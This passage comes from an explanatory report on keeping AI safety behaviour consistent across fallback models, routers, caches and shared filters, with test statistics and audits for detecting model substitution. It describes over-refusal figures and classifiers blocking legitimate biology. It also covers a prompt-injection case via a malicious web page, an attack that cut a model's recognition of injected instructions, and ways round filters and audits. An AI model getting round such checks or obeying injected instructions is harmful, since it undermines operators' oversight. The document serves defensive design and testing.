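The NBC News test of GPT-5, in which none of 20 attempts succeeded, falls in the first row. Even 300 tests without a failure are consistent with up to 10,000 failures per million harmful requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends thinking of safety as the expected number of incidents at a given volume of use.

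Repeats of the same prompt don't count as independent tests. With m answers to each of n prompts, and a correlation ρ between answers to the same prompt, the effective number of tests is

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Thirty prompts repeated ten times give 300 answers, but if the correlation between answers to the same prompt (ρ) is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 55 independent tests. If none of the answers failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent tests would give. With a fixed budget, a tester generally learns more about a path's failure rate from new prompts than from extra repeats.

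When both paths receive the same prompts, McNemar's test can show whether their failure rates differ. It ignores the prompts on which both fail or both succeed, because these don't favour either path. If 6 prompts fail only on path A and 24 only on path B, the statistic is

(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 10.8,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001. If the paths really had the same failure rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tests. An exact calculation, which is safer with small counts, gives 0.0014.

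Suppose the test had 500 prompts and both paths failed on 10 more. Their failure rates would be 3.2% and 6.8%. Comparing these percentages without pairing the results gives a p-value of about 0.009, so pairing makes the evidence considerably stronger without any extra testing. The test needs one result per prompt on each path, so a tester who runs each prompt several times can use the majority verdict.

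*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* used the test on a compressed model in English and Spanish. The rate of unauthorised calls rose by 13.8 points in English over 58 pairs (p = 0.096) and fell by 20 points in Spanish over 60 pairs (p = 0.004). A test on about 60 pairs can therefore miss a difference that would matter a lot in a product.

Comparing many paths creates false alarms. Eight paths make 28 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two pairs would look different by chance. Dividing the threshold by 28 lowers it to 0.0018, and the difference in the example above is still significant at that level.

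The highest observed failure rate is also likely to be above that path's true rate. If eight paths all failed on 2% of requests and the tester sent 100 prompts down each, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one path showed a rate of 4% or more. The tester can retest the worst path with new prompts before reporting its rate or spending money on repairs.

### Watching a live product

A product can change the day after a successful test. To detect this, its operator can record the exact model served for every answer, the policy version, the checks that ran and their results, and whether the answer came from the cache. For a cached answer, the log also needs to include the model that wrote it and the date. Recording the checks is important because an unblocked answer doesn't show whether a filter found nothing or never ran.

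It is easy to record the wrong model. When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops a streamed answer partway through, the start of the response already contains the requested model's name. The substitute's name appears later, in a marker at the point of the switch and in a list of attempts at the end. If the next message goes straight to the substitute, there is no marker, because no model declined that message. A program that counts markers would therefore miss some of the substitute's answers, but the list of attempts covers both cases.

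Ordinary monitoring can also miss refusals. Anthropic signals refusals in several ways, but only a failed input check returns an error code. Monitoring based on error rates therefore misses classifier refusals, and detecting refusals that the model writes itself requires reading the answer.

Anthropic advises developers to count both classifier refusals and fallback answers, and to set an alert on the gap between them. A growing gap may mean that part of the program sends requests without the fallback setting. Retry code is a likely source, since it often rebuilds the request.

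Live refusal rates are hard to compare between paths because each path receives different requests. Operators can avoid this problem by regularly sending a fixed set of test prompts down every path. Suppose an operator sends 50 harmful prompts a day down each path, a path normally fails on 2% of them, and five or more failures in a day trigger an alert. Each path would then produce a false alert about once every 300 days. If the failure rate rose to 10%, the chance of an alert would be 57% on the first day and 81% within two days. A rise to 4% could go unnoticed for weeks, so the operator should also check failure totals over longer periods.

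The test prompts have to skip the response cache, or it will keep returning the first day's answers. A separate test should check the cache itself, with entries that ordinary users can't receive. The operator needs the provider's permission, because a daily series of harmful requests could otherwise lead to a suspension. Fixed prompts become less representative over time, particularly if developers adjust the product until it passes them, so some should be new each month.

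### What outsiders can find out

Outside testers often can't see which model answered a request or choose the path it takes. Asking the model for its name is unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the system prompt to tell three models that they were Meta's Llama, and this usually hid the models' real identities.

A better method is to compare samples of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to a commercial endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model. They then asked whether the answers from the two sources differed more than answers from the same source did. Let x and x′ be two answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ two from the endpoint, and k the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the sources is

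average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If the endpoint runs the same model in the same way, the distance between the two groups of answers should be close to zero. To judge whether a distance is unusually large, the researchers can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart.

With an average of 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compressed or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%. It detected nearly every swap between different models, except within the Llama family, where it detected about 75%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that offered Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

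The test works less well when the provider swaps only some answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large model with answers from its 8-bit copy. When the copy wrote 20% of them, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest endpoint. For smaller models, it detected the copy less than 20% of the time even when the copy wrote every answer, much worse than Gao and colleagues' median.

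Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, designed their audit, IRIS, for partial swaps. It asks for random digits or short random strings. Models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits. Suppose a share ε of answers comes from the substitute, and a share q of the substitute's answers would be very unusual for the advertised model. The number of requests needed to see at least one unusual answer with a probability of 1 − δ is about

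m = ln(1/δ) / (εq).

If the substitute writes 10% of the answers, and half of those are answers the advertised model would almost never give, 60 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them.

The researchers tested IRIS on mixtures of real answers from 17 models. With 80 requests, it detected a 30% swap 85% of the time on average and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest samples. The 85% average covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs they had judged distinguishable in advance. If IRIS never detected a swap in the other 54, the average for all pairs would be 68%. Many of the pairs that were hard to tell apart were closely related models, which are also the ones a company is most likely to switch between.

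| Audit | What the auditor needs | Sample | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Trusted copy or earlier samples | About 250 answers | 77.4% median detection of altered models | Misses small partial swaps |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | Samples from the advertised model and likely substitutes | 80 answers | 85% detection of a 30% swap, for distinguishable pairs | Close relatives |

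Some methods need more access. A rank-based test described in *DiFR* (2025) compares each answer with typically 100 answers from a local copy of the model and needs that copy's word probabilities, so it can't be used on closed models such as GPT-6. For people who can see only a chat window, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using the summaries of a model's reasoning that some products display.

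A difference in distribution doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own temperature, word-selection limits and default system prompts, often without documenting them. Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS to compare one open model across several providers and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers, which they attribute to differences in compression and low-level software. Such differences can still affect safety, since a model may refuse less when it is compressed or given a different system prompt.

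The audits also don't measure refusals. Gao and colleagues' main test asked models to continue Wikipedia paragraphs, and a request for random digits would never trigger a safety classifier. A product that switches models only for risky requests could pass both audits. An outsider could grade the answers to harmful prompts as refusals or non-refusals and test for a difference in the grades, but this would need more samples because a yes-or-no grade contains less information than the full text.

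*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety of official models with that of shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service isn't available. Of 24 endpoints from three shadow APIs, 11 failed a test of the model's identity. Harmfulness scores ranged from about 0.23 points below the official model's to nearly twice as high. Researchers had used 17 shadow APIs in 187 papers, so some published findings about a model's safety may describe a different model. However, the identity test is probabilistic, and the authors don't claim to know which model was running or what the operators intended.

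A determined provider can defeat most outside tests by recognising likely audit prompts and sending them to the advertised model. Cai and colleagues consider the most robust answer to be hardware that runs the model in a protected part of the chip and certifies which weights are in use. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced tokens processed per second by less than 3%, but it works only if the provider agrees to use it.

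### Evaluations with fallback on or off

Fallback can change an evaluation's result without any change to the model under test. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, describes how this happens with recent Claude models. If a classifier declines a task and there is no fallback, the task usually scores zero, as if the model had tried and failed. If fallback is on, another model may complete the task, and its success counts towards the total.

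Suppose an evaluation has 100 cybersecurity tasks and the classifier declines 40 of them. The requested model solves 48 of the other 60, and the substitute could solve 12 of the 40 declined tasks.

| How the evaluation treats declined tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Fallback off, declined tasks score zero | 48% |
| Fallback on | 60% |
| Declined tasks left out | 80% |

The first score describes what a user gets without fallback, and the second what a user gets with it. The third is closest to the model's own ability, but the tasks that remain may be easier or less dangerous than the declined ones. All three scores are valid, but it would be wrong to compare one developer's 48% with another's 60% if they are different kinds of score.

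The same applies to tests of harmful behaviour. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the attacker succeeded far more often against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5. A test of Fable 5 with fallback off is therefore weak evidence of how safe a product is when it passes declined requests to Opus 4.8.

In Inspect, fallback is off unless the evaluator names one to three substitute models. The setting works only through Anthropic's developer interface. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, and in batch jobs, Inspect ignores it and shows a warning. Two laboratories could therefore run the same evaluation file on different platforms and test different paths.

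UK AISI lists Opus 4.8 as the only fallback model permitted for Fable 5, but according to Anthropic's help page, Opus 5 answers flagged biology questions in the Claude app. If both pages are current, an Inspect run with fallback on would not reproduce the app's answers to those questions.

For each answer that a substitute model wrote, Inspect records the requested model, the served model and the number of requests that fell back, including those sent straight to the substitute, so evaluators can report the two models' results separately. When a substitute answers, Anthropic doesn't send Inspect the reason the first model declined. Evaluators who need the reasons have to run the test with fallback off. They can also make Inspect report a declined task as an error, so that nobody mistakes it for a lack of ability.

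Retries need to be disclosed in the same way. Some of Inspect's agents can retry after a refusal, and one type retries up to three times by default. If a classifier declined a task at random half the time, three retries would cut the share of tasks that end in refusal from 50% to about 6%.

A fallback model may also replace the grader, because reading harmful answers may trigger the grader's own classifier. Inspect lets evaluators give the grader a separate refusal setting, and it includes fallbacks during grading in its fallback count. If a substitute graded only the most dangerous answers, the change of grader could explain part of a difference between two paths.

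## Designing products so that safety behaviour does not depend on the path

When tests find a difference between two paths, the company has to decide whether to remove it. Some developers think every path should follow the same rules and pass the same checks, while others think each model's safeguards should match what that model can do.

### One standard or several

Users see a single product and have no reason to expect a usage limit or an overload to change what it refuses. People who want a forbidden answer look for the most permissive path, so strict rules on the other paths do little to stop them. Many harms, such as threatening letters, require little capability, so even a weaker fallback model can cause them. A single standard for all paths is also easier to enforce, because every difference in refusals counts as a defect and nobody has to work out whether it was intended.

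The argument for matching safeguards to capability is that strict safeguards also block harmless work. Anthropic blocked almost all biology on Fable 5 at launch because it judged that the model could give a weapons developer help that was unavailable elsewhere. Legitimate biology often looks like dangerous biology. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against. The same classifier on a much weaker model would still block students and doctors but prevent far less harm. OpenAI similarly applies its cybersecurity checks for developers only to models it rates High or Critical.

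In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) compared 44 models and found that the least harmful one refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. Holding every path to that model's standard would probably increase over-refusal for most users.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how harm varies between models. Let f be a path's failure rate for one kind of request, h the average harm from one failure, and L the most harm per risky request that the company will accept. The path is acceptable if

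f × h ≤ L, or f ≤ L / h.

A threatening letter does about the same harm whichever model writes it, so every path needs the same limit on its failure rate. For help with writing exploits, a model whose help is a tenth as useful could fail ten times as often for the same expected harm. It therefore makes sense to use one standard across all paths for threats, self-harm and the protection of minors, and to match safeguards to each model's capability for hacking and biology.

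Capability matching relies on h, which is hard to estimate and can change, for example when a small model gets web search or better tools. Under either view, the company should know the remaining risk on every path, and someone should have accepted it. Even a weak backup model fails this requirement if nobody has tested it.

### A decision that travels with the request

Gaps often appear because each component makes its own decision from partial information. The router may receive only the text, the gateway only an API key, and the cache only a question. A product can instead make one policy decision when the request arrives, based on the user and the request, and attach a record of it to the request. For a 15-year-old who asks for a fasting plan, the record might contain the age group, the subject, the policy version and the checks that must run. The gateway uses the record to choose a backup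 if the main model is overloaded, and the cache uses it to exclude answers written for adults.

Anthropic similarly advises developers to specify its fallback setting on each request, because a shared switch or stored configuration can get out of sync with the program and leave a request without the setting.

The record helps only if every component acts on it, including the backup models. The product also has to create the record on its own server, or a caller could claim to be a verified adult.

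A routing decision made at the start can also become outdated. An agent may begin with a harmless request to summarise some web pages and then open a page that contains malicious instructions. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, even a perfect router would reduce harm by at most two percentage points if it had to choose the model before the attack arrived. This is partly because the best models already did well on the benchmark, which left little room for improvement.

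The product therefore has to reassess the risk when new material arrives. A cautious rule would let later components tighten the original decision but not loosen it. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI recommends checking each proposed action against the approved scope before the agent carries it out. The developer should deny unauthorised actions, pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them, and block actions if the check is unavailable.

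### Common checks outside the models

A company can also put the same input and output filters around all its models. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers this for models on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, an administrator chooses a filter in the company's main account, and Bedrock applies it to every model call in the accounts under it. Teams can add their own filters. If two filters set different levels for the same control, the stricter level applies, as AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains.

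Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes minimum filter settings for an organisation, a folder or a single project. Here, by contrast, the lowest level takes precedence when settings conflict, so an administrator with the right permissions can replace the organisation's minimum for one project or turn it off there. Google's filter can also run in an "inspect only" mode, which detects violations without blocking them.

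Central filters also have gaps. AWS administrators can exclude particular models from filtering, and must set up enforcement separately in each region. Callers can also mark which parts of a prompt need checking, if the administrator allows it. A draft of AWS's instructions recommends ignoring these marks so that teams can't use them to bypass the filter, but the sample policy beside that advice accepts them, so anyone who copied it unchanged would leave the bypass open.

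Some configuration errors are easier to notice than others. If an administrator enters the wrong identifier for the filter, the safeguards don't run, but the affected accounts also can't use the models. An error in LiteLLM's filter sequences can stay hidden. According to LiteLLM, a step set to "allow" ends the sequence, so a threat filter added at the end never checks requests that an earlier step has allowed.

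Few studies measure how much a shared filter reduces the differences between models. The closest test, in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), put the same filters in front of several open models. The table shows how often two of these models gave harmful answers when the harmful content of a request was in an image. Each test used 100 requests.

| Filter | Qwen3-VL-8B | Pixtral-12B |
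|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 60% |
| Two text-only filters | 4% and 4% | 59% and 61% |
| One filter for text and images | 0% | 2% |

Without a filter, the two models were 54 percentage points apart. The filter that could process images reduced the gap to 2 points, while the text-only filters didn't reduce it at all. Those filters had blocked 100% and 81% of the requests when the harmful content was in the text. A shared filter can therefore make two very different models behave almost alike, but only for content that reaches the filter.

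Another test used disguised text requests. One filter blocked 28% to 30% of them with each of two models. The models themselves refused another 34% to 44%, and 25% to 48% of the requests still got a harmful answer. The models had 8 and 12 billion parameters, so large commercial models might refuse more of what the filter misses.

A filter that has to work with every model also can't use every detection method. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, notes that detectors based on a model's internal activity need access to that model. A company usually doesn't have this access to a model it rents. This matters because such detectors can be effective and use little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared four versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and the one whose first stage was a probe of the model's internal activity was the most robust and the most efficient. A company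 that runs its own models can use probes where possible and put a common filter around everything.

The drawbacks of filtering have shrunk considerably, according to Anthropic's own figures, collected in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design. An early version of the classifiers reduced successful jailbreaks in a synthetic test from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic later put the extra computing at about 1% and reported that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month. At that rate, a product with a million harmless requests a day would still refuse 500 of them.

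Using the same filter on every path also exposes every path to that filter's weaknesses. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public filter models on 1,445 prompts. The best model overall correctly judged 91.0% of the prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of the new ones, possibly because it had seen the public prompts in training. Two of the ten models could produce harmful content instead of blocking it.

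Adding a second, different filter helps less than it may seem. If two filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful requests, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two filters that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 5.5% if the correlation were 0.5.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards and couldn't demonstrate that any two were independent. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so the same ones tended to get past every safeguard. In the main test, one safeguard, a filter model, reduced successful attacks from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six made no clear difference. Under a second kind of attack, the filter model let through 19%.

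Together, the seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless test prompts, while the researchers had predicted 60% from testing each one separately. A modern product should do much better, because the target models were small and old, and over-refusal tests tend to use prompts that look risky. The gap between prediction and result is still a good reason to test the whole path instead of adding up the results for its parts.

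### Qualified models and the cheapest acceptable choice

A company can keep a list of the models that may answer each kind of request. Anthropic's list of permitted substitutes is a simple version, and Anthropic suggests that developers name their own substitutes if they want only models they have qualified for their application.

Such a list can also add a safety limit to cost routing. Let c(m) be the cost of model m, U(m, k) the upper bound on its failure rate for requests of kind k, and L(k) the limit for that kind. The router then chooses

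the m with the lowest c(m) among models with U(m, k) ≤ L(k).

In an invented example, model A costs 1 unit per request and has an upper bound of 12%, model B costs 5 and has a bound of 2%, and model C costs 20 and has a bound of 0.5%. If the limit is 3%, A doesn't qualify, and B is the cheaper of the two that do.

| Limit for this kind of request | Qualified models | Router's choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
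| 15% | A, B and C | A | 1 |
| 3% | B and C | B | 5 |
| 1% | C | C | 20 |
| 0.1% | None | Refuse or pause | – |

The rule can add little cost if few requests need the stricter limit. If 2% of requests have to go to B, which costs five times as much as A, and A can answer the rest, the average cost is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08, or 8% more than sending everything to A.

However, this depends on recognising the kind of request. If the classifier recognises 80% of the harmful requests and the other 20% go to A, the failure rate could be as high as 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%, which exceeds the 3% limit even though B meets it. The classifier would have to recognise at least 90% of the harmful requests to keep the rate within the limit.

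The rule uses an upper bound because choosing the cheapest model that passes a test favours models that passed by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 26% chance of failing on at most 3 of 100 test prompts. If a company tries five such models and accepts an observed failure rate of up to 3%, there is a 77% chance that at least one passes. Requiring a 95% upper bound below 3% reduces that chance to about 3%, because a model must then pass all 100 prompts.

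In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on recorded answers to 19 families of tasks. Each router had to keep its error rate below a ceiling and answer a minimum share of requests. The researchers picked the cheapest router that met both conditions in an audit, then tried it on new requests. They could deploy a router in 92% of cases, but 32% of the deployed routers broke at least one condition, by an average of 3.15 percentage points.

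When Hu and colleagues used cautious bounds and an extra 5-point margin, only 0.73% of the deployed routers broke a condition, and they could still deploy a router in 86% of cases. The method usually replaced the cheapest router with another, and the average cost rose. A simple 10-point margin without the bounds did nearly as well, with 1.78% of deployed routers breaking a condition.

These results concern answer quality, and the error ceilings were 30%, 50% and 70%, far above any sensible limit for dangerous answers. Stricter limits require more test prompts. A tester needs 149 independent prompts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2%, and 598 to show that it is below 0.5%. The tester needs this many for each kind of request on each path.

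Hu and colleagues' routers fell below the minimum for answered requests more often than they exceeded the limit on errors. A router that selects models only for low failure rates could likewise choose one that refuses too much. The rule should therefore also limit over-refusal, and a model should qualify only if it meets both limits.

Routing under an error limit can save money. At the same error rate, a router in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) used 12% to 19% less computing than a random mixture of a cheap and an expensive model. But these methods' statistical guarantees generally assume that future requests resemble the test set. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tested a method like Uddin and Bauer's on 35 datasets but left changes in the kind of request to future work.

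Bhatti and Vaddina's results suggest that a model chosen for its safety on some kinds of harmful request can be much less safe on others. They repeatedly left out some categories of harmful requests, chose the least harmful of 44 models on the remaining categories, and tested it on the ones they had left out. The chosen model gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the new requests on average, although in each test at least one other model gave none. When they split the requests at random instead, the chosen model's rate was only about 3 points above the best model's. A model that qualifies for questions about weapons may therefore do badly on harassment, and a request that fits no known category should go to the model with the best overall safety record.

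Bhatti and Vaddina found that a trained safety router was only slightly better than choosing one model. In 82% to 91% of the groups of models they tried, the router sent every new request to the model they would have picked with a simple choice based on past data. For sensitive requests, a company may do about as well by using one well-tested model every time.

### When no qualified model is available

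If B is overloaded, the rule sends its requests to C. If C is unavailable too, the product has to refuse the request or hold it until B or C returns, because A doesn't qualify. If B and C fail independently and each is down 1% of the time, both are down only 0.01% of the time. Two models from the same provider may fail together, and the product would then be unable to serve these requests almost 1% of the time.

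Spare capacity matters as well, so Anthropic advises developers to allow for the expected number of refusals when they set the substitute's rate limits.

Refusing everything during an outage can block too many harmless requests for the harm it prevents. Suppose a product receives 20,000 requests a day on a sensitive subject, 500 of them harmful. If an outage affects 1% of them, refusing everything would block 195 harmless requests and 5 harmful ones. Letting A answer instead would produce at most about 0.6 forbidden answers on average. That is too many if the subject is biological weapons, but if it is violent fiction, the 195 refusals are harder to justify. The calculation assumes an ordinary mix of users, and someone who can cause the outage could send hundreds of harmful requests during it.

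For a few subjects, a refusal is itself dangerous. Someone who writes about suicide shouldn't receive an error message because two models are busy. The company can prepare a short reply with local emergency numbers for this case, have experts review it in advance, and return it without using a model.

### Flags that last beyond one message

A risk flag records that an earlier message raised concern, so that the next one doesn't return to an unqualified model just because it looks harmless. The simplest flag lasts for the whole conversation. A more flexible one fades. If s(t) is the classifier's risk score for message t, the product can keep a running score

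r(t) = max(s(t), λ × r(t − 1)),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the flag fades. With λ at 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, a message that scores 0.9 would keep the next two messages on the safer path even if they scored close to zero. The running score would fall to 0.72, then 0.58, and the third message would drop below the threshold at 0.46.

When a flag lasts beyond the message that triggered it, each false alarm can affect more messages. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages and each flag applies only to its own message, 0.5% of messages take the wrong path. If each flag lasts until the end of a 25-message conversation, the share rises to about 6.2%. The harm is small if the safer path is merely slower, but larger if that path refuses more or uses a much weaker model.

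A flag tied to a conversation disappears when the user starts a new one. Tying it to the account makes it last longer, but the company then has to keep a record of sensitive conversations, and people who share an account may inherit each other's flags. The flag also has to reach subtasks and backup models. Anthropic's server-side record of which model served a conversation doesn't guarantee this, so developers who need the flag to persist have to store it themselves.

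Some designs rely on the model itself to flag an attack. Bhatti and Vaddina found that an attacker who knew which model was answering could reduce the rate at which GPT-5.4 recognised malicious instructions by 19.6 percentage points. They then simulated a system that switched to a fallback model whenever the first model flagged an attack. The same attack increased the estimated harm with some fallback models and reduced it with others, because a missed flag increases harm only if the fallback model would have handled the task more safely. A flag from a separate classifier wouldn't depend on which model was answering, although an attacker could try to evade the classifier too.

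### Testing again after a change

A model's place on the qualified list depends on tests of a particular path, and later changes can make the results obsolete. The company can set its release process to rerun the relevant tests whenever a component changes.

| Change | What needs testing again |
|---|---|
| A new model version or compressed copy | Every kind of request that model may answer |
| The router or its threshold | Where harmful requests go, and how well the router recognises each kind |
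| A filter or its settings | Every path that uses the filter |
| The cache's key or matching threshold | Whether stored answers reach the wrong users |

A full test of three models, two endpoints and five kinds of request, with 300 prompts for each combination, needs 9,000 answers. A change to one model requires only 3,000, but a change to a filter shared by all the models requires the full test. The company may therefore be tempted to skip the test when it has to close a loophole quickly. It could instead run a short test before the release and the full one afterwards, and return to the old version if the full test fails.

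Cloud platforms automate some checks on settings. Whenever someone creates or changes a filter template, Google compares it with the organisation's minimum and rejects it if it is weaker. A weaker template that already existed when the minimum took effect may only produce a warning. AWS numbers each version of a central filter, and teams can't change a numbered version, so testers know exactly which settings they tested. Before an administrator attaches a filter sequence, LiteLLM can run sample messages through it and report the result of each step. This test shows how the filters respond, whereas Google's comparison covers only their settings.

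A provider can also change part of the path without the customer doing anything. Anthropic's default fallback setting follows the company's current recommendations, so the substitute model for a category may change. A developer who names the substitutes knows which models to test, but has to update the list when better ones appear. Providers also retrain their classifiers, so a company that rents models needs to test regularly as well as when it releases its own changes.

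### Telling users which model answered

When Anthropic's apps switch models for safety reasons, a notice and a label help users understand why the quality or tone has changed, and users can report a false alarm. The dispute over Fable 5's invisible limits showed how much some users object when they can't tell a deliberate restriction from a weak answer.

Disclosure can also help attackers. The attack on GPT-5.4's recognition required knowing which model was answering, and a visible label provides that information. Notices also make it easier to probe a classifier, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. But hiding the model's name offers only weak protection, because outsiders can often distinguish models by comparing samples of their answers. It would mainly delay a determined attacker, and it would leave ordinary users unable to tell which model answered them.

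A notice that the model has changed is more useful if it gives the reason for the switch and its practical effect, for example that the user has reached a limit and a smaller model is now answering. The model's name alone may mean little to most people. A parent asking about a child's medicine can't tell from "Answered by GPT-5.4 mini" whether the answer is less reliable than the previous one. For a cached answer, the notice could include the date a model wrote it.
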